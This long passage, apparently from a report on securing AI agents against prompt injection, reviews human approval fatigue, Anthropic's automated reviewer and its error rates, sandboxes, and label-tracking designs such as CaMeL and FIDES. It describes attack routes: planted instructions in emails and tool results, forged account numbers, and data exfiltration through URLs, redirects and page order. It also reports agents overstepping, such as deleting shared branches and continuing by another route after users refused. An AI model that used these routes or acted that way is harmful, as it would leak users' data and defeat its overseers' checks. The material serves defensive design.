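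The testers worked on a coding task in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
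|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

A second check by these testers would have added very little, since they stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. Many testers may not have read the prompts closely, or may not have understood the commands.

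Anthropic makes the reviewer and used the study to justify turning it on by default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and people whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. The testers did know that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Clearly dangerous commands are probably also the easiest for an automated reviewer to catch. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that a prompt often fails to make people look at what they are approving, but it doesn't measure what a careful person can do.

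Evidence from real projects shows a similar decline. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI assistants in 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people in the same projects did not rise. The study did not measure code quality directly, so some of the extra trust may have been justified by improvements in the assistants' code over those months.

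*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

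*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) reports an August and September survey of 203 developers that compared how they check an assistant's code with how they check its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving AI agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used the assistants. The adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts.

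Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people may overstate how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues conclude that hosts which learn from past decisions shouldn't treat repeated approval as a preference. Otherwise, a bookkeeper who clicks "allow" 30 times because she is in a hurry could end up with a permanent rule she never consciously chose.

### Rules that users write in advance

People who tire of prompts could instead make their decisions once, before the assistant starts. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. It attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary and 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond the user's request. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read private messages.

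Participants in the first group approved or refused each action themselves. In the second group, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Group | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time, including writing rules |
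|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Automated reviewer first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, people's own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than reviewing each action, mainly because most of the rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "never" for only 16. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them (67%). The group that saw every action approved only 40% of its overreach actions. Yan's data don't show why the rates differed, but people who had written rules may have felt that they had already taken care of safety. The rule-writing group reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups.

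None of the necessary actions involved private information, so "never" would have blocked all the unwanted reading without blocking anything necessary. Only 10 of 35 people chose it, though they had no way to know beforehand that the necessary actions wouldn't involve private information.

In the second group, the reviewer identified all seven overreach actions and referred them to people, who approved 46% of them. The reviewer could only ask for approval, not block the actions itself. Other systems that combine a reviewer with a person in this way could also allow overreach that the reviewer has detected.

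The simulation put no real money or data at risk, and much of the overreach looked helpful. For example, most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan recruited some participants later for the rules group only, but the original randomly assigned sample gave a similar result. The findings apply to broad categories. Narrower rules may work better, such as the firm's rules for the invoice assistant, which determine in advance how most payments are handled.

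### How Anthropic's automated reviewer works

Claude Code's auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, sends actions to an automated reviewer. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps for individual and team subscribers, many of whom don't write code.

Claude can read and search files, and edit files in the project folder, without review. Shell commands, web requests, connector calls and changes outside the folder go to the reviewer unless a narrower permission rule already allows or blocks them.

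According to Anthropic's early 2026 account of the design, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls. The host removes the assistant's own explanations so that the assistant can't argue the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because an attacker's text usually enters through them. Fixed instructions tell the reviewer how to work out what an action really does and whether the user authorised it. Users can change the settings that define which systems to trust and which actions to block. The default settings contain more than 20 blocking rules, which cover actions such as mass deletion, switching off logs and sending internal data to outsiders.

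The review has two stages:

1. **A quick filter.** The model answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately.
2. **A closer look.** If the filter flags an action, the model considers the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the assistant receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the host goes back to asking the user for approval. In the early 2026 design, the host ended the run if no user was present.

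Removing tool results can deprive the reviewer of information it needs. With the invoice assistant, the reviewer would see the request "process this morning's invoices" and a payment call with an account number, but not Miller's record, which arrived as a tool result. It therefore couldn't distinguish Miller's account from a forger's, and might allow both payments or block both. The firm would still need the permission rule that compares the account with the accounting system.

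### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic tested the early 2026 version on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

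An overeager action is an attempt to help that goes further than the user allowed. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete the copies on the shared server as well. The reviewer missed about nine of 52 overeager actions (17%), so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

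Suppose an assistant carries out 10,000 actions, and 10 of them are dangerous. With these error rates, the reviewer would produce:

- dangerous actions caught: 10 × 0.83 = 8.3
- dangerous actions missed: 10 × 0.17 = 1.7
- harmless actions blocked: 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40

The automated reviewer would catch about 8 of the 10 dangerous actions and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones, so roughly five out of six blocks would be mistakes. This error rate is tolerable if a false block only makes the assistant try another way. The quick filter alone would catch one more dangerous action but block about 850 harmless ones. A person who performed like the paid testers would catch one or two of the 10 dangerous actions.

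At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto include a block, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but false blocks alone could produce that figure if sessions were about that long.

Anthropic has since changed the reviewer so that it can check whether a code repository is public before the assistant uploads to it, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The reviewer is also supposed to refuse some actions, such as sending secrets outside, even if the user asks for them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the reviewer with artificial examples during a two-week trial. After the changes, the reviewer missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half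 of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier 17%, or with the 11% of commands the reviewer missed in the tester study, because each test used different actions. Anthropic hasn't published a new result for the 52 overeager actions, which came from real work and are probably the most relevant to everyday use.

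Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This supports the tester study, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

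*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tests auto mode with AmPermBench, a benchmark of requests that deliberately leave the target or extent of a task unclear. The reviewer missed some actions that went beyond the user's authority. This fits Anthropic's own finding that judging consent is the difficult part, but the requests were unusually ambiguous, so the results don't measure how often the reviewer fails in ordinary work.

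*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a different weakness: the reviewer judges a command without knowing what it will do. For example, "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a file in the project controls what it deletes and could also make it delete the source code.

The researchers built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a harmful tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approval. They replaced the built-in reviewer with their own system, Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. Caper records which files the command changed and whether it tried to contact the internet, then gives this record to a reviewing model. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the copy to its earlier state. With Caper, 6.9% of the tasks ended in harm. It also blocked 2.0% of the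 harmless versions of the tasks, compared with 3.9% for the built-in reviewer.

Caper and auto mode both used the same OpenAI model as the reviewer in these tests, so the percentages don't measure auto mode as Anthropic supplies it. The model made much better decisions when it could see a command's effects. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study also did better when they had more information about what an action would do.

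### Approving a plan

A host can ask for approval of a whole plan before work begins. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of single actions. People evidently engage more with plans, perhaps because plans are rarer and easier to understand. However, users often reject a plan just because they would prefer another approach, so the 39% figure doesn't show that people are good at finding dangers in plans.

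The best argument for plan approval is that only the user knows what she wanted. Wang and colleagues argue that a person must therefore be involved. Requests are often vague, a model can't supply information the user never gave it, and an attacker may be able to deceive the reviewing model too. As of April 2026, they had found no product that relied on a model to check actions against the user's intentions. Auto mode now does largely that by default, and the tester study suggests it outperforms inattentive people. The commands in that study were dangerous whatever the user wanted, however, so the result doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' argument.

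People can review an assistant's plan to catch misunderstandings before any damage occurs, without having to judge every command. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 65% said they stepped in because an assistant had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, while only 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

A plan approved at the start of a task can't include facts the assistant hasn't yet discovered. The bookkeeper could easily approve "Check the invoices and pay those that match" without knowing which accounts will receive money. The invoice assistant could instead read and compare everything first, then show her one list with each supplier, amount and account. By then it will have read strangers' emails, so the host should again take the account numbers from the accounting system.

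An approved plan is only advisory if the assistant can depart from it. To enforce an approved list of payments, the host would have to allow exactly those payments and refuse or ask about any others. For longer tasks, one approval may not be enough. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the final result, since an early mistake can ruin the steps that follow.

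Refusals need the same precision. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. The researchers recommend that hosts let users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out an approach. If the bookkeeper refuses an email to Miller, she may want different wording or no contact with Miller at all. The host could enforce the second choice with a rule that denies every message to that supplier.

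### Making actions reversible

Approval in advance matters less if someone can undo the action afterwards. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of damage and looked at how easily people could recover from it. Where this was known, 31% of cases were easy to repair, 29% took considerable effort, and 40% could not be fully repaired. People are more likely to report serious losses publicly, so the 40% figure is probably too high.

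YoloFS is a file system that sets an assistant's changes aside until the user accepts them. The assistant can work without interruption, inspect what each command changed and return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews the actual changes all at once and keeps or discards them.

In tests on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the assistant noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still pending the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, the assistant succeeded as often as usual, in 99% of cases, and interrupted the user less. Users may still pay too little attention during the final review, especially if the list of changes is long, but they make this decision only once, after the effects are known.

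Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or revealing a password to a stranger. YoloFS therefore requires approval before the assistant reads sensitive files, and Caper keeps commands off the internet during the trial run. The same problem limits both methods for the invoice assistant. Its most harmful actions, such as bank payments, take place in other companies' systems, so it can't try them out and then reverse them.

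A delay can make some of these actions reversible for a while. The mail connector could save drafts, and the accounting system could hold payments until four o'clock so that the bookkeeper can cancel them. Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions, with a way to cancel or undo them. A delay helps only if someone checks the waiting actions, so an unattended assistant would need a hold that lasts until a person releases it.

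| Method | What the person judges | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve single actions | One call, just before it runs | Can stop an irreversible action | Attention falls as prompts accumulate, and one call may hide a longer chain |
| Approve a plan | The goal and the main steps | Catches misunderstandings early with few interruptions | Leaves out later discoveries, and binds the assistant only if the host enforces it |
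| Make actions reversible | The actual result | The assistant can work freely and correct its own mistakes | Doesn't work for leaked data, and only for a limited time for payments and messages |

The firm could combine the three. The assistant would save invoices without asking, as long as the file store keeps earlier versions. It would put routine payments on one list for the bookkeeper to release each afternoon, and prompt her separately only for a payment above the limit. If that happens once a week, she is more likely to read the account number than if she has already clicked "allow" 50 times that day.

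## Sandboxes, network limits and data-flow tracking

Training, filters and approval prompts rely on a model or a person to judge correctly. Other defences limit what the model can do even if it has been deceived. A sandbox restricts the files, programs and network connections that a command can use. Data-flow tracking records where each value came from, so the host can refuse a payment if the account number came from a stranger's email.

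### Sandboxes and the keys inside them

The operating system enforces a sandbox, so its limits apply however a command is worded. In 77 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues studied, limits on a host's built-in file tools didn't apply to shell commands. For example, the host might refuse to open a file with its reading tool, but the model could still print it with the command "cat". Blocking "cat" would achieve little, because many other commands can read a file. A sandbox can block access to the file for all of them.

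Of the six coding assistants in the study, Codex and Cursor run shell commands in a sandbox by default but offer to rerun a failed command outside it. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot in VS Code use a sandbox only if the user turns it on, and OpenCode has no sandbox.

Sandbox problems contributed to 41 of the reports. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate work, such as building a project or running its tests, and repeated offers to continue without the sandbox pushed users to switch it off. Of the 207 reports of actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm outside the project folder. A sandbox around that folder could have prevented much of this harm, but even a working sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it.

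A sandbox suits the script in the firm's invoice skill because the script only has to read one invoice and print a result. The firm can run it with access to only that file and no network connection, so even a malicious version could not send the firm's records anywhere. The payment and mail tools need their own limits because they work through connectors outside the sandbox.

A program can leak any password or key it can read. Zhong and colleagues include a case in which an assistant leaked credentials that the sandbox shared with it. A safer design keeps the key in a separate program outside the sandbox, which checks the destination of each request, adds the key and forwards the request. As with an OAuth token that the client holds, a hijacked script can't copy the key but can still use it by sending requests, so the forwarding program has to decide which requests to accept.

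### How a permitted destination carries data out

Network limits are often a list of permitted websites. When a program opens a web address, the site receives the whole address and usually logs it. If an attacker gets the assistant to open an address on the attacker's site with the firm's bank details added to it, the attacker can read those details in the site's log.

Allowing only well-known sites blocks the simplest version of this attack. But OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a check on the first site can miss the final destination. Tenable (2025) used this weakness to bypass an earlier link check in ChatGPT. Bing's search results used bing.com links that forwarded to the sites in the results, so the researchers could reach other sites through a domain that ChatGPT permitted.

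Shared services cause a similar problem without any forwarding. A list that permits GitHub so that the assistant can read the firm's code may also let it comment on a stranger's public project, because both requests go to the same domain. The firm's own mail server is also a permitted destination, and it will deliver a message to anyone. The host therefore has to check the account, recipient or exact address as well as the domain.

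### What Safe Url checks

OpenAI's Safe Url checks exact addresses. It relies on a web index that a crawler builds from public pages, with no access to users' conversations or accounts. The check has three steps:

1. The assistant is about to open an address automatically.
2. The software looks for that exact address in the index.
3. If the address is there, the assistant can open it. If not, the software tells the assistant to try another site or shows the user a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation.

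An address that appeared on the public web independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the bookkeeper's data. An address ending in her supplier's account number would almost certainly not be in the index. According to OpenAI, the mechanism also covers page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. Apps inside ChatGPT run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks the user for consent.

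OpenAI says the check guarantees only that the assistant won't quietly leak a user's data through the web address itself. The page may still contain lies or hostile instructions, and the check doesn't cover emails that the assistant sends through a connector.

An assistant can also leak data through its choice of which addresses to open, as in the ZombieAgent attack. In principle, an attacker could get ten pages into the index, one for each digit, and the order in which the assistant opened them could reveal the 20 digits of a German bank account number. This would be slower and more conspicuous than putting the number in one address, so the check still makes theft harder. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* similarly concludes that attacks have become more complex but the problem isn't solved. Claude's web-fetching tool is also designed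 to prevent such leaks, but Willison reports in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that Ayush Paul found a hole in it in 2026.

### Two models, only one with tools

Restricting which addresses a model can reach does not prevent it from misusing its other tools. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed keeping outside text away from the model that chooses tool calls. His design has a privileged model, which takes the user's request and can call tools, and a quarantined model, which reads outside text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them.

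Suppose the bookkeeper asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and shows it to the bookkeeper. The privileged model receives only the two names, so a command hidden in the email can't lead it to call a tool.

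Willison allows one exception, for answers from a fixed set of categories such as "invoice" or "not an invoice". The controller may pass these on from the quarantined model because it can verify that they contain nothing else.

He called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that exposes the privileged model to raw text could undo the protection. The quarantined model could also write a message that tricks the user into sending data out herself.

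In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind identified another weakness in the pattern. An attacker may not need to change the plan if they can change a value in it, such as the account number that the quarantined model extracts from an email.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds labels to Willison's pattern to protect the values. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it turns a request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For "pay the new invoice from Miller", the program could look like this:

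```python
email = read_mail(sender="Miller", newest=True)
amount = ask_reader("Find the amount due", email, format=Money)
record = look_up_records("Miller")
create_payment(account=record.account, amount=amount)
```

CaMeL would handle it as follows:

1. **Plan.** The privileged model writes the whole program from the bookkeeper's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. It has not read any email.
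2. **Run.** A special interpreter executes the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it with labels that record its source and who may read it.
3. **Read.** The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return an amount of money. The amount receives labels based on the email's.
4. **Check.** Before the payment, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their labels. The interpreter makes the call only if the policy permits it. A host can instead ask the user when a label doesn't meet the policy.

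If the email contains a request for the firm's supplier records, that request may corrupt the quarantined model's output. But the program has no line that sends mail, and nothing in the email can add one. The worst the text can do here is change the amount.

This protection assumes that the request, the system prompt and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it would not have stopped AgentForger. A malicious skill could also corrupt the plan if the host passed the skill to the privileged model as trusted instructions.

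### How labels combine

The label rule is that a result inherits the restrictions of all its inputs. One label records whether a value is trusted, and another lists who may read it:

- trust(result) = trusted only if every input is trusted
- readers(result) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2) ∩ …

The sign ∩ means that only people on every list remain. In the request about Miller, the labels could be as follows, where Becker is another supplier:

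| Value | Source | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name "Miller" | The bookkeeper's request | Yes | Anyone |
| Amount on the invoice | Miller's email | No | The firm, Miller |
| Account in Miller's record | Accounting system, looked up under the name in the request | Yes | The firm, Miller |
| Becker's prices | Accounting system | Yes | The firm, Becker |
| A message quoting the invoice and Becker's prices | Both of these | No | The firm |

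*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample rule for payments that forbids an untrusted recipient or amount. The payment in the program above would fail this rule because its amount comes from an email, even though its account comes from the firm's own record. The bookkeeper would have to approve it, or the program could take the amount from the order the firm placed. If the payment went to the account printed on the invoice, both the recipient and the amount would break the rule.

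A second rule could let the assistant send a message only to people who may read everything in it. The assistant could then send Miller a query that quotes Miller's own invoice, but not the message with Becker's prices, because only the firm is in both {the firm, Miller} and {the firm, Becker}. The permission rules for the invoice assistant checked a message's recipient but not its content. Labels partly fix this without interpreting the message, because the model's text would inherit the label on Becker's prices even if it paraphrased them.

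### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES uses the same label rule but keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. It hides only the data that would add a restriction to the context (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). If an email's date is trustworthy and its text isn't, the planning model sees the date, but a variable name replaces the text.

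The planning model can have a model without tools extract information from a variable, or it can open the variable itself. If it opens an untrusted variable, its whole context becomes untrusted, and the host refuses any tool call that requires a trusted context. In CaMeL, the planning model cannot open variables itself.

FIDES can also account for how much information a value can carry. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar. The quarantined model first answers only yes or no. The planning model reads this answer, then has the quarantined model put the date and participants into a fixed form, which goes to the calendar tool. A policy can let the assistant act on the yes or no because an attacker can't fit an instruction into it. Free text from the same email would remain untrusted.

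| | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A complete program, written before any outside text arrives | One tool call at a time |
| Outside text | The planning model never sees it | Hidden in variables, which the planning model can open at a cost |
| Before a tool call | A policy checks the arguments and their labels | A policy checks the labels of the context and the arguments |
| Next step depends on a document | Only if the program already contains a branch for it | Possible through short, fixed answers or by opening the text |

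### Results on AgentDojo

The first results for FIDES are now history, since they come from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on AgentDojo against an ordinary assistant and none against FIDES with its policies on. Without attacks, the two completed these shares of the tasks:

| Tasks | Ordinary assistant, no policies | Ordinary assistant with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
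|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding text in variables reversed part of the drop in task completion that the policies caused, except on travel tasks, where GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time.

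Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with newer models and compared it with their own assistant, Randori. Randori runs on software whose label tracking they proved correct, and a computer checked the proof. Randori's planning model may endorse some outside data, marking it as acceptable for a certain use. It does this in the plan, before it could have read any hostile text.

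| System | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 0 of 432 |
| | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% | 0 of 432 |
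| | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |

The totals differ because many of the attacked CaMeL runs did not finish. The completion rates come from only 16 different tasks, with margins of error of about 19 to 27 percentage points.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL resisted almost every attack even with its policies off. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that a sensible plan would never contain, so writing the plan first was usually enough to stop the attack. Turning the policies on stopped the few remaining attacks, but CaMeL then completed little more than half as many tasks. That drop doesn't justify leaving the policies off, because AgentDojo contains few attacks that change only the values within a correct plan, and a real attacker would concentrate on those.

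A stronger model doesn't remove this cost, as Sharma and colleagues' tests of CaMeL with Claude Sonnet 5 showed.

The effect on running costs is less clear. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) say in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that defences of this kind use more tokens than training or filters. An extra model has to read the outside text, though it can be smaller and cheaper than the planning model. Nikolaou and colleagues reduce waste by checking CaMeL's program before it runs. If its last step would break a rule, their system rejects the program and has the model correct it.

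The check can also enforce rules about the order of events, which CaMeL's own policies can't easily express. For example, a firm could require the assistant to close every query it opens with a supplier before finishing its task.

### When the next step depends on a document

An assistant can't plan some requests in advance. If the bookkeeper says "do what Miller asks in his email", the right tool call depends on the email's contents. Costa and colleagues classified 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks as depending on data in this way, compared with 5% of its office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks.

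The planning model can write a program that bypasses the restriction and removes its protection. In one banking task, the assistant must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With CaMeL's policies off, the planning model sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every tool. The file's contents then determined which tool ran, so an attacker who changed the file could choose any of them. Two of the five successful attacks on CaMeL in the table happened this way.

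SARA, a system described in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), lets the model read outside text but doesn't let that text authorise actions. If a user asks the assistant to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, a search result may supply the file's name. If the same result contains an instruction to send a copy to someone else, SARA should refuse, because neither the user's request nor an earlier authorised step supports that recipient. ToolFence makes a similar distinction for the arguments of a tool call.

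SARA kept attack success at or below 0.63% in its four main test settings, which included AgentDyn, a benchmark of tasks that depend on information the assistant finds while working. But SARA relies on a model to judge whether the request supports a tool call, and that model can be wrong. SARA therefore gives up CaMeL's firm guarantee to handle more open-ended work.

The firm processes invoices the same way every day, so it has an easier option. It could write the program once, have someone check it and run it each morning, using a model only to read the invoices. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers that recommends this kind of trade-off, with designs that make an assistant safer by preventing it from solving arbitrary tasks.

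### False facts in legitimate fields

Labels record where a value came from and can't show whether it is true. Both successful attacks on Randori used a task in which the assistant had to pay a bill described in a text file. The attacker replaced the file's contents with a false payment request, and the assistant paid it. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers had found the same case and excluded it from the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack but also couldn't pay a bill from a genuine file.

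The invoice assistant can avoid the forged account number because the firm has its own record of the account. For other facts, the assistant has no second source. An electricity bill has no matching order, so the amount can only come from the bill. An invoice may also state that the goods have arrived. Labels can't verify these claims, so someone has to check the meter or the warehouse.

Labels don't prevent misleading summaries either. The quarantined model might follow an instruction in an email to leave out an unpaid bill, and no tool call would break a rule.

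### Labels that spread

The payment to Miller worked because the bookkeeper named the supplier. Her usual request, "process this morning's invoices", doesn't name one, so the program has to take the supplier's name from an email and use it to look up the record. Under the strict rule, the record gets the same label as the email, so the account number becomes untrusted even though it comes from the firm's own accounting system. Every payment would then need approval, and 30 invoices would produce 30 prompts.

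A narrow exception can stop the spread. Software could compare each invoice with the firm's open orders and return either one matching order or nothing. The policy could treat that order as trusted, since the email only affects which order is chosen from the firm's own list. A forger could at most make the firm pay a genuine supplier for a genuine order too early. But somebody has to decide on and maintain each exception, and a careless one lets untrusted email content control payments again.

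Labels can reduce the number of approval prompts compared with requiring approval for every action that matters. Kolluri and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo with o3-mini, a 2025 model. An ordinary assistant needed an average total of 48.2 approvals across the benchmark tasks it completed. Adding labels and policies reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8, with similar completion rates. Their system, Prudentia, shows the planning model the labels so that it can avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily. It completed 59.1% of the tasks without any approvals, compared with 24.3% for the ordinary assistant.

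Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text instead of approving each action that follows from it, so an email that lists ten jobs needs one endorsement rather than ten approvals. This is convenient when the email comes from a colleague. But if the bookkeeper endorses a stranger's invoice, she accepts everything in it, including any instruction she overlooked, and the host no longer stops the resulting payments. The number of approvals is also a meaningful measure only if she answers each one correctly, and the studies of approval fatigue give little reason to expect that.

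### Gaps in the tracking

A guarantee based on labels holds only where the software tracks them. Garby and colleagues found several gaps in CaMeL, including one that arises when a program skips a step. Suppose a program sets a public note to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if a secret account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never changes the note, so the note keeps its public label and anyone who reads it learns that the balance is high.

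CaMeL also reruns a program after an error, but its data-flow tracking doesn't cover the code that does this. An attacker could learn a little of a secret from whether each attempt failed, and repeat this until they had all of it. CaMeL also treated untrusted text as trusted once a program inserted it into a longer sentence.

Labels can also get lost when one assistant passes data to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one assistant coordinated two others and each used CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One assistant fetched the data, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinator put the summary into a sentence and passed it to the assistant that sends messages. That assistant treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted instruction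 and added an email to the attacker.

The proposed remedy is to pass instructions and data separately, with labels on the data. In the researchers' tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each assistant used CaMeL on its own and 0.0% with the remedy. The remedy also reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly for the strongest models. The invoice assistant also needs to keep the labels when it saves files. Otherwise, a stranger's invoice will look like the firm's own document the next time the assistant opens it.

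### Labels in Microsoft's products

Microsoft has begun to add labels to products, though so far only as experiments. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced that developers could use FIDES in Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building assistants. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a trial in GitHub's command-line assistant. Users must turn the trial on, and it covers only selected GitHub tools. GitHub's connector can label the text it returns as public and untrusted if it comes from a public project, or as private and trusted if it comes from a private one.

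These labels let the host block an assistant from posting in public once it has read both a stranger's public comment and the company's private code. But the labels are fairly coarse. If an employee copied an outsider's text into a private project, the connector would still mark that text as trusted.

If a developer forgets to label a tool, the Agent Framework version of FIDES treats everything the tool returns as trusted and public by default. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. Until the default changes, a firm that adds a mail connector without labels would get no protection from the emails the connector brings in.
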